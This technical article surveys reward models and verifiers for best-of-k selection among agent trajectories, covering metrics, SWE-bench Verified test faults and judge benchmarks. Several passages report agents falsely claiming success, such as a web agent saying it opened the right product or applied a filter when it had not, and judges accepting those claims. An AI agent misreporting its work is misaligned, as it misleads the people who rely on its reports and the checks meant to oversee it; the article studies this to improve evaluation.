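# Reward model generalisation and best-of-k selection failures in agent trajectories

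## Agents, trajectories, reward models and best-of-k selection

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works on a task in a loop. The model chooses an action, a tool such as a command shell carries it out, and the model reads the result before choosing the next action. Because language models draw their output at random from a probability distribution, the same agent can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Best-of-k selection uses this variation by having the agent make k attempts at the task. A second trained model, called the reward model, scores each attempt, and the one with the highest score becomes the answer.

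Best-of-k selection only works if the reward model scores good attempts higher than bad ones. The reward model learns this from a limited set of past attempts, and an agent can fail in ways unlike anything in that set. When the reward model scores such a failure above the successful attempts, selection discards a correct answer that the agent had already produced. Each extra attempt may be correct, but it may also be a failure that the reward model scores too highly, so the success rate of the selected attempt can level off or even fall as k grows.

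The possible gain from selecting among several attempts is large. Zainullina, Golubev and colleagues (2025) point out in *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents* that if a model gets each decision right 80% of the time and cannot repair its mistakes, its chance of getting T decisions right in a row is 0.8^T, or about 11% for ten decisions. In their tests on 50 coding tasks, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 22% of the tasks on an average attempt, but at least one of five attempts succeeded on 46% of them.

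### One task, from issue to patch

*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) includes a complete attempt by a coding agent. The policy, the model that produces the actions, was GPT-4 Turbo. SWE-agent was the scaffold, the program around the policy that supplies its tools, prompts and command format.

The task came from requests, a Python library for sending web requests. A user had reported that when the request method was given as bytes, the library converted b'GET' to the literal text "b'GET'", including the prefix and inner quotation marks, and the server returned a 404 error. The agent received this report, called an issue, and a copy of the code.

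The agent then took ten actions, writing a short thought before each. It looked for the file sessions.py, found two copies and opened the one that did not look like a build artefact. It searched for builtin_str, the function blamed in the issue, and at line 428 inserted a check that decodes the method name if it is in bytes. It then created a small script, filled it with a request of the kind that had failed, and ran it. The script printed the status code 200, indicating success. The agent deleted the script and submitted its work, and the scaffold returned the patch, a list of changed lines that contained two lines of code and a comment.

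The trajectory includes the issue, the agent's thoughts and actions, and whatever the environment returned after each action, including long stretches of source code unrelated to the bug. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, write it as τ = [o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, oₙ, aₙ], with alternating observations o and actions a. The trajectory does not include the verdict that the patch passed, which came from tests that the agent had never seen and that ran on the patched code after the submission.

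Judging such a record by reading it takes care. The agent's script ended by printing that it had completed successfully with no errors, but it would have printed the same line after a 404, so the status code was the only real evidence of a repair. Length is also a poor guide to success. Successful attempts in Pan and colleagues' collection averaged roughly 19 turns and 19,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read). Failed attempts were about as long on average, but their lengths varied far more. A quarter of them stopped within nine messages, and a tenth ran to 100 or more.

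### Training a reward model to answer YES or NO

The first step is to collect attempts. Pan and colleagues built SWE-Gym, an environment with 2,438 tasks from 11 Python projects, none of which are in the benchmark they later tested on. They ran agents on these tasks with GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and their own fine-tuned version of the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B as policies. Attempts are on-policy data if they come from the policy that the reward model will later judge, and off-policy data if they come from other models.

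An attempt is labelled a success if its patch passes the tests and a failure otherwise, so no one has to read it. The researchers dropped trajectories longer than about 32,000 tokens, which left 1,318 successes (875 on-policy and 443 off-policy). They matched these with 1,318 failures drawn at random from the same two sources.

The next step is fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing language model. The input is a prompt containing the whole trajectory and the question of whether the assistant resolved the user's request. The prompt also lists points to consider, such as edge cases, errors in the final solution, and whether the assistant checked that its solution worked. The correct output is YES for a success and NO for a failure, and training raises the probability of the correct word, as in any other language-model training.

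A bare YES or NO would leave many ties among k attempts. The score therefore comes from the probabilities behind the answer. If l_y and l_n are the log-probabilities that the model assigns to YES and NO as its next token, then

r = exp(l_y) / (exp(l_y) + exp(l_n)).

Suppose the model puts probability 0.72 on YES, 0.08 on NO and the remaining 0.20 on other tokens. Then r = 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.08) = 0.9. The formula leaves out the 0.20 and always gives a number between 0 and 1, which Pan and colleagues treat as an estimate of the probability that the attempt succeeded. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) uses the same approach with far more data.

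Once trained, the reward model scores an attempt without running any tests. Researchers call this execution-free checking, as opposed to execution-based checking, which runs tests to judge the attempt. They also often call the reward model a verifier.

The reward model's input can be smaller than the full record. MoatlessTools, another scaffold, takes the policy through fixed stages, so there is no free-running conversation to score. Pan and colleagues instead gave the reward model the task description, the relevant code and the patch. They also kept at most two successes per task, since easy tasks would otherwise have supplied most of the positive examples.

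### Critics that predict the expected reward

Zainullina and colleagues trained a different kind of reward model, a critic, which estimates the action-value Q(s, a) after every turn. Q(s, a) is the expected reward if the agent, with history s, takes action a and then continues in its usual way. The reward is 1 if the final patch passes the tests and 0 otherwise, so Q is the probability that the attempt will succeed, ignoring any discount for later rewards.

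A linear layer with a single output replaces the last layer of Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters), so the model produces a number instead of probabilities over tokens. A special marker closes each of the agent's turns, and the output at that marker is the value of the turn. Training ignores the output everywhere else and minimises the squared difference between the output at the marker and a target.

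For the last turn, the target is simply the reward. Earlier turns need a rule, because the tests grade only the end. The Monte Carlo rule hands the final outcome back to every turn, shrunk by a factor γ for each turn in between. It is noisy, since a sensible fourth action gets a target of 0 if the agent blunders at turn twenty. One-step temporal-difference learning takes the critic's own estimate for the next turn as the target, which is steadier but passes the critic's errors along. The method that the researchers used, TD(λ), blends the two:

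G_t = γ [(1 − λ) Q(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}) + λ G_{t+1}],

where G at the last turn is the reward. Setting λ to 1 gives the Monte Carlo rule and setting it to 0 gives the one-step rule. When the critic had to choose among candidate actions, λ = 0.7 worked best.

The critic scores a finished attempt by the value of its last action. For that action, the critic and the YES/NO model estimate the same quantity, because the prediction that minimises squared error on a 0-or-1 outcome is the probability of a 1. The critic can also score unfinished attempts, which the YES/NO model is not trained to do, and its output can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. Because Q depends on which policy will finish the task, Zainullina and colleagues included a policy identifier in the critic's prompt. None of their 80,000 training trajectories came from GPT-4o, and for its attempts they used an identifier that had never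 appeared in training.

### Measuring the selection

In this invented example, an agent makes three attempts at each of four tasks. Each table cell gives the reward model's score for one attempt and whether that attempt passed the tests.

| Task | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.62, pass | 0.92, pass | 0.22, fail | attempt 2, pass |
| B | 0.58, pass | 0.14, fail | 0.95, fail | attempt 3, fail |
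| C | 0.26, fail | 0.88, pass | 0.54, fail | attempt 2, pass |
| D | 0.66, fail | 0.18, fail | 0.85, fail | attempt 3, fail |

Pass@1 is the success rate of a single attempt. Four of the twelve attempts pass, so it is 33%, which is also the average result of picking one of each task's three attempts at random. Pass@3 is the share of tasks with at least one success among three attempts. Tasks A, B and C meet this condition, so it is 75%, the most any selector could achieve. Best@3 is the share of tasks for which the selected attempt succeeds. This happens for A and C, so it is 50%, which is 17 points above random selection and 25 points below the maximum.

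Task D was lost because none of the attempts succeeded. Task B was lost because the third attempt is a high-scoring error, a failed trajectory that the reward model scores above the successful one.

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, define the same measure formally for single responses from chat models. Let S_k be a random sample of k attempts, let g(s) be 1 if attempt s succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let R(s) be its score. Then

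Best@k = E[ g( argmax_{s ∈ S_k} R(s) ) ] and Pass@k = E[ max_{s ∈ S_k} g(s) ],

with the average also running over tasks. Plotting Best@k against k gives the best-of-k curve, and Pass@k is the ceiling above it. In practice researchers make one pool of attempts per task and average over random subsets of size k; Pan and colleagues drew 100 subsets for each point. In the example, Best@k goes from 33% to 50% and stays at 50%, while Pass@k goes from 33% to 58% to 75%. The right-hand end of such a curve deserves less trust than the middle, because when k equals the size of the pool there is only one subset to look at.

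Notation varies between papers. Many use N instead of k, and Shum and colleagues write RM@K for Best@k. The term "best-of-N" can mislead, because some papers use it for the ceiling, which is the score of an oracle selector that already knows the test results. A curve of those scores involves no reward model, so it is evidence only about the policy.

Two further measures use the scores directly. The first, AUC, is the probability that a random successful trajectory scores higher than a random failed one. The table has 4 successes and 8 failures, which make 32 pairs. The success scores higher in 24 of them, so the AUC is 0.75, where guessing would give 0.5. Most of those pairs compare attempts at different tasks, but selection only compares attempts at the same task. The second measure is therefore accuracy on within-task pairs. There are only six, and the reward model orders five of them correctly.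 The two measures can differ because a reward model whose scores reflected only how easy each task is could reach a respectable pooled AUC and still be useless for choosing among attempts at one task.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the gap between scores and success rates. Sorting the twelve attempts by score gives three groups of four. The top group has an average score of 0.90 and a success rate of 0.50, a gap of 0.40. The middle group averages 0.60 and also succeeds half the time, a gap of 0.10. The bottom group averages 0.20 and never succeeds, a gap of 0.20. The ECE is the average of these gaps weighted by group size, which is 0.23. Shum and colleagues illustrate poor calibration with a score of 0.9 that corresponds to a 60% chance of being correct.

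A reward model can be poorly calibrated and still select well. Halving every score in the table would cut the ECE to 0.12 without changing any pick or the AUC. The balanced training set in the YES/NO recipe also distorts the scores without affecting selection. Suppose a reward model is perfectly calibrated on data that are half successes, and then scores attempts by a policy that succeeds 20% of the time. A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 in the training data. If nothing else differs, the lower success rate divides those odds by four, so the true chance of success is 69%, but the attempts stay in the same order. Rescaling that preserves this order can't fix a high-scoring error like the one on task B, because there the order itself is wrong.

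### SWE-bench Verified and its faults

Most of the measured curves come from one benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects, including the requests bug. Each task pairs an issue with the change that the project's developers made to resolve it. To succeed, the agent's patch must pass all the tests that came with that change, which the agent doesn't see. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed, while others check that everything else still works.

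The benchmark is a repaired version of SWE-bench, which appeared in 2023 and contained many tests that rejected good patches. In 2024 OpenAI had software developers screen 1,699 of the tasks, with three reviewers for each, and kept 500. The research group Epoch AI describes its own runs of the benchmark on a page titled *SWE-bench Verified*, which repeats an earlier estimate that 5–10% of the remaining tasks are faulty and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

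The estimate looks too low. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. That percentage does not apply to the rest of the benchmark, because the audited tasks were the hard ones, but the 82 faulty tasks alone make up 16% of the full set.

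The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was narrow tests, which require implementation details that the issue doesn't mention. In one task from the code checker pylint, the tests import a function named get_annotation, so they crash on a patch that solves the problem under any other name. Another 18.8% of tasks had wide tests, which check for behaviour that the issue doesn't ask for. For example, a task from the algebra library sympy describes one bug, but its tests cover three. *What the Specification Did Not Say* (Ding, 2026) found that on a different benchmark, SWE-Milestone, code units whose tests depended on an unstated name or path failed in 80.6% of runs, against 48.4% for comparable units without that dependency.

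Models may also have memorised some of the tasks, because the projects are public and language models train on public code. OpenAI probed GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and each reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* reports less direct evidence of memorisation. Given only the text of an issue, without the code, models named the faulty file with up to 76% accuracy, but with at most 53% for projects outside SWE-bench.

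Tests can also be too lenient. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked maintainers of such projects to review patches that had passed, and many were not fit to merge. The requests patch suggests one reason, since it duplicated a helper function that the library already had. No test would catch that, but a reviewer might object. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. OpenAI's probes found that models had seen some of those tasks too, though the cases were rarer and milder.

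A "fail" label therefore sometimes means that the work is correct but not in the expected form. The problem is probably worse in training data because, as Shum and colleagues note, automated pipelines assemble most of it using tests whose quality hasn't been checked. A reward model trained on such labels learns to give lower scores to some correct work. It may also learn to favour whatever distinguishes the passing attempts, such as a function name that happens to match the one in the original project.

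Flawed tests and task descriptions distort the measured Best@k and Pass@k curves. If the reward model picks a correct patch and an overly narrow test rejects it, the result is wrongly counted as a high-scoring error. If one attempt in many passes because the policy guessed or remembered an unstated name, Pass@k rises, but the reward model may be unable to tell that attempt from equally sensible ones. A reward model that judges on the merits therefore cannot close part of the gap between Best@k and Pass@k. In small samples, even one flawed task matters. Zainullina and colleagues used 50 tasks for most of their experiments, so each task accounts for two percentage points, and one of them, django-14725, requires a parameter that its description does not explicitly ask for. With at least 82 doubtful tasks in the full set, a curve that flattens near 80% may be limited by the tests rather than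 by the reward model.

Comparisons within one pool of attempts are more reliable than absolute scores. Best@k and pass@1 share the same tasks, tests and policy, including anything the policy memorised in training, so much of the distortion affects both. Some of it does not cancel, because reward models also start out as language models, and one that had seen the original fix in training could recognise a matching patch without evaluating it.

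## How well reward models generalise to agent trajectories

A reward model always has to rank attempts it has not seen before. This is a bigger problem for agents than for chatbots, because trajectories vary in more ways than single answers do.

The number of possible trajectories grows exponentially with the number of turns. If an agent has five sensible actions at each turn, ten turns allow 5¹⁰ sequences, or nearly ten million. Real attempts are often much longer. *Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) gives a typical range of 10 to more than 100 turns, and 100,000 to more than 500,000 tokens. The environment also varies. A live website changes from week to week, a simulated customer answers differently each time, and the output of a test command depends on the agent's earlier edits.

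A single late mistake can also make an otherwise good trajectory fail, and a language model judge can miss it. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) describes an agent that had to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. It found the right cereal and added it to the cart, but stopped without buying it. Another agent looked up a travel time correctly, then reported the task as unfeasible instead of giving the answer. A language model judge marked each attempt as a success.

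Attempts at the same task do have a lot in common, though. Gill and colleagues collected 50 attempts per task from each of three policies and used a standard text encoder to turn each action and each reply into a vector. Simple classifiers, each trained on about 33 labelled attempts at a single task, predicted the outcomes of the remaining attempts with an AUC between 0.77 and 0.95. A reward model used for selection normally has no labelled attempts at the task it is scoring, so it has to rely on what it learned from other tasks.

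### What can change between training and use

New attempts can be out of distribution because the policy, scaffold, type of task or attempt length has changed. Each change can cause the reward model to score an attempt too highly for a different reason.

A new policy may behave differently from the policies in the training data. Suppose those policies wrote "all tests pass" only when it was true. The reward model may learn to treat that sentence as a sign of success, and it would then give high scores to failed work from a policy that writes the sentence regardless. A stronger policy's failures may also be harder to detect. Many failed trajectories in Pan and colleagues' collection stopped after a few messages, and a reward model can learn to spot those without learning to check a finished but incorrect patch.

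A new scaffold changes how trajectories are recorded. For example, suppose a reward model has learned to give lower scores to attempts that contain error messages. If the new scaffold truncates long outputs, it may remove those messages, making a failed attempt appear error-free.

The signs of good work change when an agent faces a new kind of task. For example, calling several tools is sensible when the agent has to gather information, but a mistake when none of the tools is relevant.

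The decisive turn is a smaller part of the record in a longer trajectory. If the record exceeds the reward model's context window, part of it must be cut. If only the end is kept, the model's input may include a confident summary but not the earlier mistake it is based on.

These changes tend to come together, since a newer policy often runs for longer and in a different scaffold. Gill and colleagues separated two of them. They trained a small neural network, Precog-RM, which receives four successful and four failed attempts at a new task and scores further attempts by whether they look more like the successes or the failures. The policies were DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-Next-80B and GPT-5-mini, and the tasks came from three benchmarks covering customer service, function calling and medical diagnosis.

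The network's performance fell modestly when it scored a policy it had not trained on. On unseen tasks from the same benchmark, its AUC averaged about 0.86 when it had trained on the policy it was scoring and 0.795 when it had trained on one other policy. Training on two other policies raised the average to 0.835, although the second policy added no new tasks.

Changing the benchmark had a much larger effect. In a smaller experiment with a single training run, a network trained on attempts at customer-service tasks scored 0.906 on new ones, compared with 0.826 for the same network with random weights. On the other two benchmarks, the trained network averaged 0.687 and the untrained one 0.740, so training on customer-service tasks made the network worse at the others.

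These figures don't transfer directly to ordinary reward models. The labelled examples make Precog-RM's task easier, but its network is trained from scratch, whereas a reward model built on a language model has already learned something about most kinds of task.

### Telling good trajectories from near misses

*Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models on Plan-RewardBench, a set of 1,171 pairs of trajectories in which an agent uses software tools. Both trajectories in a pair respond to the same request with the same tools available. The reward model has to choose the better one, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

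The pairs belong to four families. Complex planning (484 pairs) tests whether the agent splits a request into the right steps and adapts when the user changes the requirements. In robust error recovery (361 pairs), a tool fails or returns nothing, and a good agent works out why instead of repeating the same call. In tool irrelevance or unavailability (275 pairs), no tool can do what the user wants, so the agent should answer directly or admit the limitation. In safety refusal (51 pairs), the user asks for something harmful, sometimes after many harmless turns.

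Wang and colleagues wanted the worse trajectory in each pair to be a hard negative, meaning one that can't be identified from superficial cues such as length or formatting. About 70% of the trajectories came from ordinary runs by several models, which supplied natural mistakes. For another 22%, a language model took a highly rated trajectory, kept the tool calls and their outputs, and rewrote the agent's text to introduce one fault, such as following a requirement that the user had since changed. Fixed rules produced the remaining 8%, for example by altering a budget or repeating a failed call. In most groups, the better and worse trajectories have nearly the same average length.

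A panel of language models scored the trajectories against written criteria, and a further comparison had to confirm each preference. Two people who compared 291 of the pairs agreed well with each other. The labels still reflect the models' preferences, which are a weaker standard than passing a set of tests.

The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy for each of the three kinds of evaluator tested. Scalar reward models, like the reward models for coding agents, score each trajectory separately with a single number. Generative reward models take both trajectories and generate a critique before choosing one. General judges are ordinary language models given instructions for the comparison but no special training.

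| Group of pairs | Scalar reward models (6) | Generative reward models (3) | General judges (12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning, single-turn, easy | 56–80% | 72–75% | 57–85% |
| Planning, multi-turn, hard | 49–66% | 59–62% | 36–69% |
| Error recovery | 49–75% | 62–67% | 52–75% |
| Tool irrelevance | 55–67% | 61–69% | 50–76% |
| Safety refusal | 49–59% | 57–62% | 41–85% |
| Average of all seven groups | 53–69% | 65–66% | 51–70% |

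The general judge Qwen-Plus had the best average, 70.0%, and a scalar reward model with 70 billion parameters was close behind at 69.2%. Size alone did not help much, since a scalar model with 27 billion parameters averaged 52.8% and one with 7 billion averaged 67.0%. Performance in one family also did little to predict performance in the others. GPT-5 was the best judge of safety refusals, at 84.8%, but scored only 45.8% on hard multi-turn planning, which is worse than guessing.

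Accuracy below 50% suggests a consistent preference for the wrong trajectory, and Wang and colleagues found several such preferences. Evaluators rewarded agents for completing the original plan after the user had changed it, for making unnecessary tool calls instead of answering directly, and for retrying a failed call unchanged. In long safety conversations, a run of helpful turns often outweighed a harmful one at the end. An agent could show any of these patterns without doing the task correctly, so each could give a wrong trajectory a high score.

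The effect of trajectory length on accuracy is less clear than the benchmark's summary suggests. Accuracy averaged 58.5% on trajectories of up to 5 turns, 60.2% for 6–15, 68.3% for 16–20, 61.0% for 21–30 and 57.5% for 31 or more. The low accuracy on the shortest trajectories is probably due to the kind of task, because tool-irrelevance pairs, which average 2.2 turns, make up a large share of that group.

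The decline on the longest trajectories looks more like an effect of length, and it was much steeper for scalar reward models. They fell from 64.8% at 16–20 turns to 52.0% beyond 30 turns, while the general judges fell from 71.8% to 65.8%. Wang and colleagues also found that several evaluators did worse than chance on inputs above 32,000 tokens. This evidence is thin, because no single trajectory in the benchmark reaches 30,000 tokens and few pairs can exceed 32,000 combined. Coding agents often produce records that long in a single attempt.

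Plan-RewardBench deliberately collects difficult pairs, so a reward model with 70% accuracy on it would not necessarily misjudge 30% of ordinary pairs. Accuracy on the benchmark does seem to predict how useful a model is for selection. Wang and colleagues had a Qwen3-32B agent make four attempts at each task in a function-calling benchmark and let five evaluators choose among them. Random choice scored 49.3, and a perfect selector would have scored 61.5. Qwen-Plus reached 55.1, almost half of the possible gain. A scalar reward model with 66.5% accuracy on Plan-RewardBench reached 52.1, and a judge with near-chance accuracy on Plan-RewardBench gained almost nothing over random choice.

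### Training on some tasks and selecting on others

The scalar reward models in that comparison were trained mostly on preferences between chat answers, so agent trajectories were unlike most of their training data. In *AgentRM*, Xia, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on trajectories from the start and found considerably better transfer.

Their agent, based on LLaMA-3-8B, explored three text environments: Webshop (online shopping), Alfworld (household chores) and Sciworld (science experiments). A tree search branched from intermediate points in each attempt and estimated the value of each point from the final results of the branches below it. A language model with a numerical output, like the critic of Zainullina and colleagues, then learned to predict these values.

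Xia and colleagues first compared two uses of training data from a single environment: fine-tuning the policy itself, and fine-tuning a reward model that chose among five attempts by the policy. The table shows the change in score for the fine-tuned policy before the slash and for the fine-tuned reward model after it.

| Trained on | Tested on Webshop | Tested on Alfworld | Tested on Sciworld |
|---|---|---|---|
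| Webshop | +3.6 / +9.0 | −34.3 / +5.7 | −44.4 / +16.3 |
| Alfworld | −8.4 / −2.1 | +36.5 / +7.0 | −33.2 / −0.1 |
| Sciworld | −42.7 / +0.0 | −35.1 / +4.8 | +20.9 / +14.4 |

In environments outside the training data, the fine-tuned policy lost 33 points on average, while selection with the reward model gained about 4. Xia and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning a policy makes the actions it has seen more likely and all others less likely, whereas predicting a value depends less on the exact wording of actions.

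Part of the contrast comes from the design of the comparison. A fine-tuned policy can break down completely in a new environment, whereas a reward model only chooses among attempts by a policy that still works. Even random choices would do about as well as a single attempt, so the better test of generalisation is whether selection produced a clear gain in an unseen environment. It did in three of the six cases. In the others, the change was close to zero or slightly negative.

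The main experiment trained one reward model on all three environments and tested it on nine tasks, six of them unseen. The policy, the original LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, made five attempts at each task, and the reward model chose one. For comparison, the same policy made one attempt in which it always took its most likely action.

| Unseen task | Number of test cases | Single attempt | Best of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
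| BabyAI | 112 | 52.1 | 70.6 |
| Jericho | 20 | 22.5 | 30.0 |
| PDDL | 60 | 37.7 | 33.3 |
| Maze | 25 | 52.0 | 80.0 |
| ToolQuery | 60 | 76.1 | 82.1 |
| ToolOperation | 40 | 41.6 | 43.9 |

The score across all nine tasks rose from 52.7 to 61.5. An untrained 8-billion-parameter judge given the five attempts produced a score of 52.1, so the gain depended on learning from trajectories. The reward model also worked with policies that had not contributed to its training. It raised LLaMA-3-70B's score from 62.4 to 74.9 and improved a weaker fine-tuned agent's by 5.9 points.

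This is good evidence that a reward model can help on new tasks and with new policies, but the individual numbers are rough. BabyAI resembles two of the training environments, and the large gain on Maze amounts to seven test cases. Most scores measure how much of the task the agent completed, so a failed attempt can still earn partial credit if the reward model selects it. The single attempt involved no random sampling, so it differs from a random pick among the five. The drop on PDDL, a set of planning games, could therefore mean that the reward model chose badly or that the sampled attempts were worse than the single one.

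Five attempts are also too few to reveal rare errors. Suppose 1% of a policy's attempts are failures that the reward model scores above any success. The chance that five attempts include at least one such failure is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%. On the 60 PDDL cases, this would spoil about three selections at most, and good selections in the other cases could easily hide the loss. With 128 attempts, the chance is 72%.

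Xia and colleagues increased the number of attempts from 8 to 128 on PDDL. Results kept improving with the reward model described above, but got worse with an implicit reward model once the number of attempts was large enough. An implicit reward model derives its score from how much more likely each action is under a trained model than under a reference model. With five attempts, it had scored 54.7 across the nine tasks, against 52.7 for a single attempt. A positive result at k = 5 therefore does not show that a reward model is safe to use at larger k, although the experiment with more attempts covered only one task.

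### Failed runs that read like successes

Research on agents that use websites and desktop software looks more closely at cases where a judge approves a failed attempt. Most of it covers general-purpose judges rather than trained reward models, and it measures how well they label each attempt as a success or failure rather than how well they choose among attempts.

For AgentRewardBench, six experts labelled 1,302 trajectories by four language models on 351 web tasks. Lù and colleagues tested 12 judges and focused on precision, the share of approved trajectories that had succeeded. The most precise judge, GPT-4o, reached 69.8% and recognised 83.1% of the successful trajectories. If 30% of all trajectories had succeeded, these figures would mean that it approved about 15% of the failures.

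Judges often erred because they relied on the agent's account of what it had done. One agent had to open the product in the second row and second column of a page. It opened the second product in the first row but wrote that it had found the right one, and the judge repeated the claim. Another agent failed several times to apply a search filter, then stated that it had succeeded, and the judge accepted that too.

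Judges have improved since then, but the same weakness remains. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng et al., 2026) collected 1,019 trajectories from web, phone, Windows and Ubuntu environments, and three people labelled each one. Of 27 judges, Claude Opus 4.8 was the most accurate at 89.7%, and it caught 88.9% of the failed runs. Qwen3-VL-30B, a much smaller open model, caught only 46.3%. Every judge's most common error was accepting an incomplete task as finished, which made up two-thirds of errors overall.

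Sun and colleagues also selected 284 hard trajectories, mostly ones the human labellers had disagreed on. About 70% were failures, many ending with a false claim of success. Claude Opus 4.8 fell to 69.7% accuracy, about what a judge would get by always answering "fail", and Qwen3-VL-30B caught 1.5% of the failures. Training helps, but a reward model that Sun and colleagues trained specifically to reject false successes still caught only 60.1% of failures in the hard set, compared with 86.2% in the full set.

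Combining judges barely improved accuracy, because they tended to make mistakes on the same trajectories. A majority vote among the top three was only about one point more accurate than the best judge alone. The judges' input mattered more. Removing the text of the agent's thoughts and actions changed 22.7% of the verdicts, whereas choosing different screenshots changed 5–7%.

Removing the agent's thoughts but keeping its actions lowered accuracy by 1.8 points. Xia and colleagues likewise found that their reward model's overall score barely changed, from 61.5 to 61.1, when it was trained and run without the agent's thoughts. Withholding the thoughts therefore reduces performance only slightly, although neither experiment measured whether it prevents high-scoring errors.

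The rate of wrong approvals also depends on how the judge examines the evidence. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) introduces a judge that first lists the task's requirements and then looks for the most relevant screenshots for each one. It approved 1% of the failed runs in one set of 140 trajectories and 8% in another set of 106. An older judge, WebVoyager, approved 45% and 60%. When upgraded to the same underlying model as the new judge, WebVoyager approved 10% and 28%.

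The 8% is more informative about the new judge, because the judge's designer had used the first set to refine it. The judge also rejected about a third of the successful runs. That would be a serious problem when an agent has made only one attempt, but it matters less in best-of-k selection if another attempt has succeeded.

Some judges can have very high precision in the setting they were made for. In *CUA-Universe* (2026), annotators examined 480 trajectories that a judge had accepted across 16 applications. They confirmed 475 as full successes, and the other five had completed part of the task. This check did not cover unfamiliar agents or environments.

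Some trajectories are wrongly labelled as successes and others as failures, which makes all these comparisons less reliable. Rosset and colleagues re-examined 30 trajectories that AgentRewardBench's experts had labelled successful and considered 8 of them failures. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a check of OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of desktop tasks, in which one annotator found 37 successful attempts that the official test scripts had rejected and another found 35. A judge that approved those attempts would appear to be wrong, as with the narrow tests in SWE-bench Verified.

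### Average accuracy and the top of the ranking

Even with perfect labels, these benchmarks would mostly miss the rate of high-scoring errors, which is what matters for best-of-k selection. Average accuracy is a poor guide to that rate.

Two reward models can have the same AUC of 0.90, and so the same 90% accuracy on pairs of one success and one failure, but differ in how often they pick a success from a larger set. Suppose model A scores 10% of successes below every failure, model B scores 10% of failures above every success, and both rank everything else correctly. If an agent makes one successful attempt and four failed ones, model A picks the success 90% of the time and model B picks it 66% of the time (0.9⁴). With 31 failed attempts, model A still picks the success 90% of the time, but model B picks it only 4% of the time.

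The share of failed runs that a judge approves is more relevant to selection, but it depends on a fixed threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, a failed attempt that scores 0.6 counts as a wrong approval, yet it does no harm when a successful attempt at the same task scores 0.9. The same failed attempt would be selected if the best successful attempt scored only 0.55, and a yes-or-no verdict cannot distinguish the two cases.

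Measuring high-scoring errors requires many scored attempts by one policy at each task. In OSReward, one to three agents attempt each task. *CUARewardBench* (2025), another benchmark of desktop tasks, excludes tasks that no agent solved and tasks that nearly all agents solved, so it focuses on those where selection could help. However, its trajectories come from seven agents, so it does not test selection among repeated attempts by a single agent. Gill and colleagues collected 50 attempts per task, which suits this measurement better, but their published results are AUCs, which average over the whole ranking.

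The number of failures also limits what a benchmark can detect. OSReward contains 579 failed trajectories. If one failure in a thousand received an extremely high score, there would be a 56% chance that the benchmark contained no such failures.

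## How the amount and mix of training data change best-of-k results

To trace high-scoring errors to the training data, researchers need many attempts at each task and several reward models trained on different data. Shum and colleagues had both for coding agents. They trained reward models on different amounts and mixtures of data and used the results to design a final model, SWE-RM.

### The data behind SWE-RM

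Three policies generated the training attempts: Qwen3-Coder-Flash (Flash), the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Max (Max) and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. They ran in two scaffolds, OpenHands and SWE-agent, on tasks from about 170 projects. The tasks came from SWE-Gym and three similar collections: SWE-rebench, which gathers real issues automatically; SWE-smith, which inserts bugs into working code; and R2E-Gym, which derives tasks from past code changes.

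About 100,000 of the more than 400,000 attempts were usable. Many of the rest were surplus failures, incomplete runs or runs with malformed tool calls. Shum and colleagues also dropped every task that no attempt had solved, because such tasks often have faulty tests or descriptions. Training followed the YES/NO recipe, with the finished patch added after the trajectory. The reward model started as Qwen3-30B-A3B, a language model with 30 billion parameters that uses about 3 billion of them for each token.

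For testing, each policy made 32 attempts at each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Flash had a pass@1 of 51.6% and Max 67.0%. Shum and colleagues pooled all of a policy's attempts to compute AUC and ECE. One percentage point of Best@k equals five tasks. For k below 32, they averaged Best@k over five random draws.

### From 500 to 100,000 examples

The main experiment used five training sets, each sampled uniformly from the different policies and task collections. The last column shows how many times training updated the model's weights, assuming that every run used the batch size of 128 examples and the single pass through the data that Shum and colleagues list.

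| Training examples | ECE | Weight updates |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.481 | 4 |
| 2,000 | 0.158 | 16 |
| 5,000 | 0.232 | 39 |
| 25,000 | 0.137 | 195 |
| 100,000 | 0.067 | 781 |

Best@k generally rose as k grew with more than 20,000 training examples, but could fall with fewer than 5,000. Increasing the training set from 25,000 to 100,000 examples improved selection only slightly further. These thresholds are approximate because no training set had between 5,000 and 25,000 examples.

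The effect was also moderate. Shum and colleagues' graph of the five curves runs from 50% to 58%, so the best and worst models differed by less than eight points. That range fits Flash, but the finished SWE-RM reached 62.0% with Flash, above the top of the graph, so the curves probably come from an earlier setup.

Calibration changed more. The ECE with 500 examples was seven times that with 100,000. An ECE of 0.48 is about what a reward model would get by answering YES to every Flash attempt with complete certainty, since 48.4% of them fail. More data did not always improve calibration, as the model trained on 2,000 examples was better calibrated than the one trained on 5,000. Good calibration also doesn't guarantee good selection. A reward model that scored every Flash attempt 0.516, the success rate, would have an ECE of zero but would choose at random.

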